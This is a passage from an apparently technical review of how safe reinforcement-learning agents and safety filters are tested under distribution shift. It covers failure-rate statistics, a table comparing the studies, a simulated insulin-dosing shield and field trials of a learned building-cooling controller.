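*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler illustration. If every training goal lies on a black square of a chessboard and every test goal on a white one, the test goals are new, but each is surrounded by black squares, so an agent may reach it by blending routes it already knows. For SCARED's main tests, the researchers therefore moved obstacles and goals from the centre towards the edge. They class as easier their running tasks, where the held-out target speeds came from within the training range.

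Kirk and colleagues also rank the kinds of change by difficulty. Numerical values between those used in training are probably the easiest, followed by new combinations of familiar categories, such as a known trolley in a known lobby. Numerical values beyond the trained range are harder, and new categories, such as the loose cable, are hardest. When a change requires extrapolation, they see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to respond correctly unless it has built-in prior knowledge or can adapt online.

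A robot in a real building will probably sometimes have to extrapolate beyond its training conditions. Suppose ten independent factors affect the robot, and each stays within its trained range 95 per cent of the time. All ten are within range at once only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Many benchmarks cannot separate these cases because they generate their levels from random seeds. In Procgen, a collection of video games that includes CoinRun, an agent usually trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Researchers cannot tell from a seed whether a level has a wider gap than any in training or just a different arrangement of familiar gaps. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments in which researchers can set individual factors and randomize the rest.

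### What a count of failures can establish

TRAM hit the barrier in a share p = 0.209 of n = 1,000 episodes. The usual 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ] = 0.209 ± 0.025, or 0.184 to 0.234.

This interval accounts only for chance variation within one environment, with one barrier and one library of source policies, so it does not show how the method would perform in other buildings. Suppose engineers run 200 episodes in each of five buildings and find hit rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The average is 21 per cent over 1,000 episodes, and the formula gives an interval of 18.5 to 23.5 per cent. But the sample for estimating the hit rate across buildings of this kind is only five buildings, and the interval for the average building runs from about 3 to 39 per cent. Testing in more buildings would narrow this interval much faster than running more episodes in the same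 five.

When no failures occur, the formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which is plainly wrong. The better question is how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising. For 300 independent trials, the 95 per cent limit solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1.0 per cent.

If a robot makes n deliveries without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 delivery in 10,000 would therefore require about 30,000 deliveries without a failure, which would take about two years at 40 a day.

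The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are ten runs in each of 30 layouts, and the layout decides whether the robot fails, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. Consecutive steps of one episode are even less independent, so a thousand safe steps are weaker evidence than a thousand safe deliveries.

Engineers can detect a difference between two methods with fewer trials by running both from the same starting positions. Suppose the unadapted robot fails on 30 of 100 starts and the adapted one on 20. If the engineers analyse the runs as two separate samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose they compare the runs start by start and find that the outcomes differed on only 20 starts, with only the adapted robot succeeding on 15 and only the unadapted one on 5. If the methods were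 equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

### Three seeds and the frozen policy

Training is also random, because two runs of the same algorithm start from different weights and gather different experience. Researchers therefore repeat training with several random seeds. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses three seeds and 40 test episodes, and presents this as recommended practice.

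Three seeds can be enough to detect a large difference in average performance, but they are too few to detect rare bad runs reliably. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of three runs will produce one, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. After three good runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of bad runs is still 63 per cent.

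An operator running a policy with frozen weights only needs to know how that policy behaves, and can spend the whole testing budget on it. How the method performs across training seeds matters when someone is choosing a method from published results or when engineers train a replacement.

### How the main studies compare

The table shows what kind of evidence each study provides:

| Study | Change | Source of the hazard information | Distance from training | Environments and repetitions | Setting |
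|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (CCPO) | New limit | Operator enters a budget | Six new budgets inside the trained range, four outside | 5 tasks | Simulation |
| Chehade and colleagues (TRAM, navigation) | New hazard | Operator supplies a barrier and a risk formula | New barrier, same robot and floor | 1 task and 1 barrier in the main test, 1,000 episodes | Simulation |
| Agrawal and colleagues (AnySafe) | New hazard | Operator supplies a picture | New forbidden place, familiar objects | 1 driving task with 250 starts, 1 arm task with 30 replayed sweeps | Both |
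| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (TCA-DPC) | New hazard | Operator supplies a penalty | New forbidden regions, same arm task | 3 layouts, 50 runs each | Simulation |
| *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (SCARED) | Hidden obstacles or a new speed | Cost signal after each violation | Obstacles move from centre to edge, while new speeds stay in range | 5 environments, 100 budgets each | Simulation |
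| *Adaptive Shielding* | New dynamics, and extra hazards in most tasks | Known safety margin, with physics inferred from movement | Physical factors outside the trained range | 8 robot and task pairs, 3 training seeds, 100 episodes each | Simulation |
| Lin, Peng and Bansal | New obstacles and dynamics | Laser scanner and the robot's own slip estimate | New maze, oily floor | 5 planner and policy pairs, 10 hardware runs each per floor | Both |
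| Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (UNISafe) | Failure nobody described | Disagreement among prediction models | Situations missing from the records | 1,000 starts in a block task, 50 replayed Jenga runs | Both |

In the first four rows, a person has already described the hazard or limit correctly, so those tests measure only how well the agent uses a good description. In a real building, a manager may mark the wrong end of the corridor or send the closure notice ten minutes late. Engineers could test the effect of such errors by shifting the marked area by a metre or delaying the message, and recording how quickly violations rise.

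The hardware evidence is limited. The largest set of real-robot runs with a filter switched on is from Lin and colleagues, who did 100 runs divided between two floors.

### Tests by other teams

This evidence includes no independent replications. The figures for TRAM, SCARED and AnySafe all come from the teams that developed them, and no study in the table repeats another's experiment.

The closest substitute is a rival team's test of an existing method as a baseline. Liu, Li and colleagues found that the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded tight budgets and was too cautious with loose ones, including on more complex tasks. Cao and Bansal found a slippery zone that UNISafe did not detect. Amiri and colleagues found a map on which DiRecT never succeeded. Each test exposed a weakness that the method's developers had not shown. However, a rival team has reason to choose conditions that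 suit its own method, so these tests are more useful for finding failures than for ranking methods.

Shared benchmarks would help, but few make the kinds of changes this test needs. Of the roughly 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed in 2021, 36 per cent varied the reward and 35 per cent the dynamics. Far more varied the layout or the appearance, which are easier to program. The more recent *OOD-RL-Bench* changes sensors and physics, but it scores detectors rather than the behaviour of an agent that adapts. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast testing of safe reinforcement learning, could make it practical to run dozens of seeds, although speed alone would not make the test cases more novel.

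A medical benchmark comes closest to what an operator needs. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They covered three forms of the disease and treatment and three age groups, for 72 combinations across the eight algorithms. Patients respond differently, and the agent cannot observe the parameters that cause the differences. With every type of algorithm, policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke those limits on new patients.

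The researchers then added a shield without retraining the policies. The shield predicts how each candidate dose and meal will affect blood glucose, and it refits a few coefficients to the patient's recent record, much as *Adaptive Shielding* does for a robot. With two of the stronger algorithms, it increased patients' time in the healthy range (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre) by 13 to 14 per cent.

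Two design choices limit the shield's protection. First, it makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, if the policy prefers a risky dose to a safe one by 99 to 1 and the shield subtracts 5 from the risky dose's log-probability, the policy still recommends the risky dose 40 per cent of the time. Second, the shield pauses its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Readings below 70 already count as dangerously low, so the predictive check is off in part of the range where the patient most needs help. A separate rule applies only below 60.

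This benchmark, which used only simulated patients, supports the case for filters with results from a problem far from robotics. It isn't independent evidence, because Kwon and Feng worked on both the benchmark and *Adaptive Shielding*.

### A learned controller in two working buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides field evidence on changing an agent's constraints during operation. Teams at DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to run the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each experiment lasted three months.

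Every five minutes, the software considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. An ensemble of networks predicted the energy use of each one and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The software kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the ensemble's mean prediction of a quantity, σ its disagreement, α a caution factor and u the limit. From the remaining combinations it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for disagreement. Suppose the predicted water temperature is 7.0 degrees, σ is 0.2 and α is 1. The combination passes with a limit of 7.5 and fails with a limit of 7.1. Changing u needs no retraining, as long as the networks already predict the quantity it applies to.

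Building staff revised the constraints. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action. At other times, they barred the learned controller from sensible actions that the ordinary controller took. The teams worked out with Trane which limits to correct or relax. This shows that people can adjust a learned controller's constraints in a working plant, and also how hard those constraints are to write down. However, relaxing a limit that was too strict is easier than adding one for a hazard that has just appeared.

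Luo and colleagues ran the plant with the learned controller and the ordinary one on alternate days, and discarded the two hours after each handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. They show constraint results for one of the experiments, in which the learned controller met its limits about as often as the ordinary one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

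The team retrained the networks every day, so this was not adaptation without updates. They retrained because sensors drift, dirt gradually makes a chiller less efficient, and cleaning or recalibration can suddenly change the readings. Savings grew during the experiment, and Luo and colleagues suggest extra data, software fixes and cooler weather as possible causes. They could not separate these effects, so it is unknown how well the system would have performed without retraining.

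One of their checks would also work for a frozen agent. The ordinary controller had rarely varied its actions, so a network trained on its records could predict energy use accurately while ignoring the actions, which would make it useless for choosing between them. To test for this, the engineers changed one action at a time and compared the predicted effect with what they knew about the plant. For instance, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy at low demand and saves it at high demand. These checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Before trusting the parcel robot's world model to plan a route across a wet floor, its engineers could likewise check whether it predicts a longer slide when they lower the friction.

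None of these works documents operators changing the limits of a fixed learned controller while it was running in regular service. A cooling plant would be a good place to test this, because small, brief violations are tolerable there and an ordinary controller is ready to take over. The operators could add a third controller to the daily rotation, with its weights frozen from the first week, and apply every change of limits to all three.
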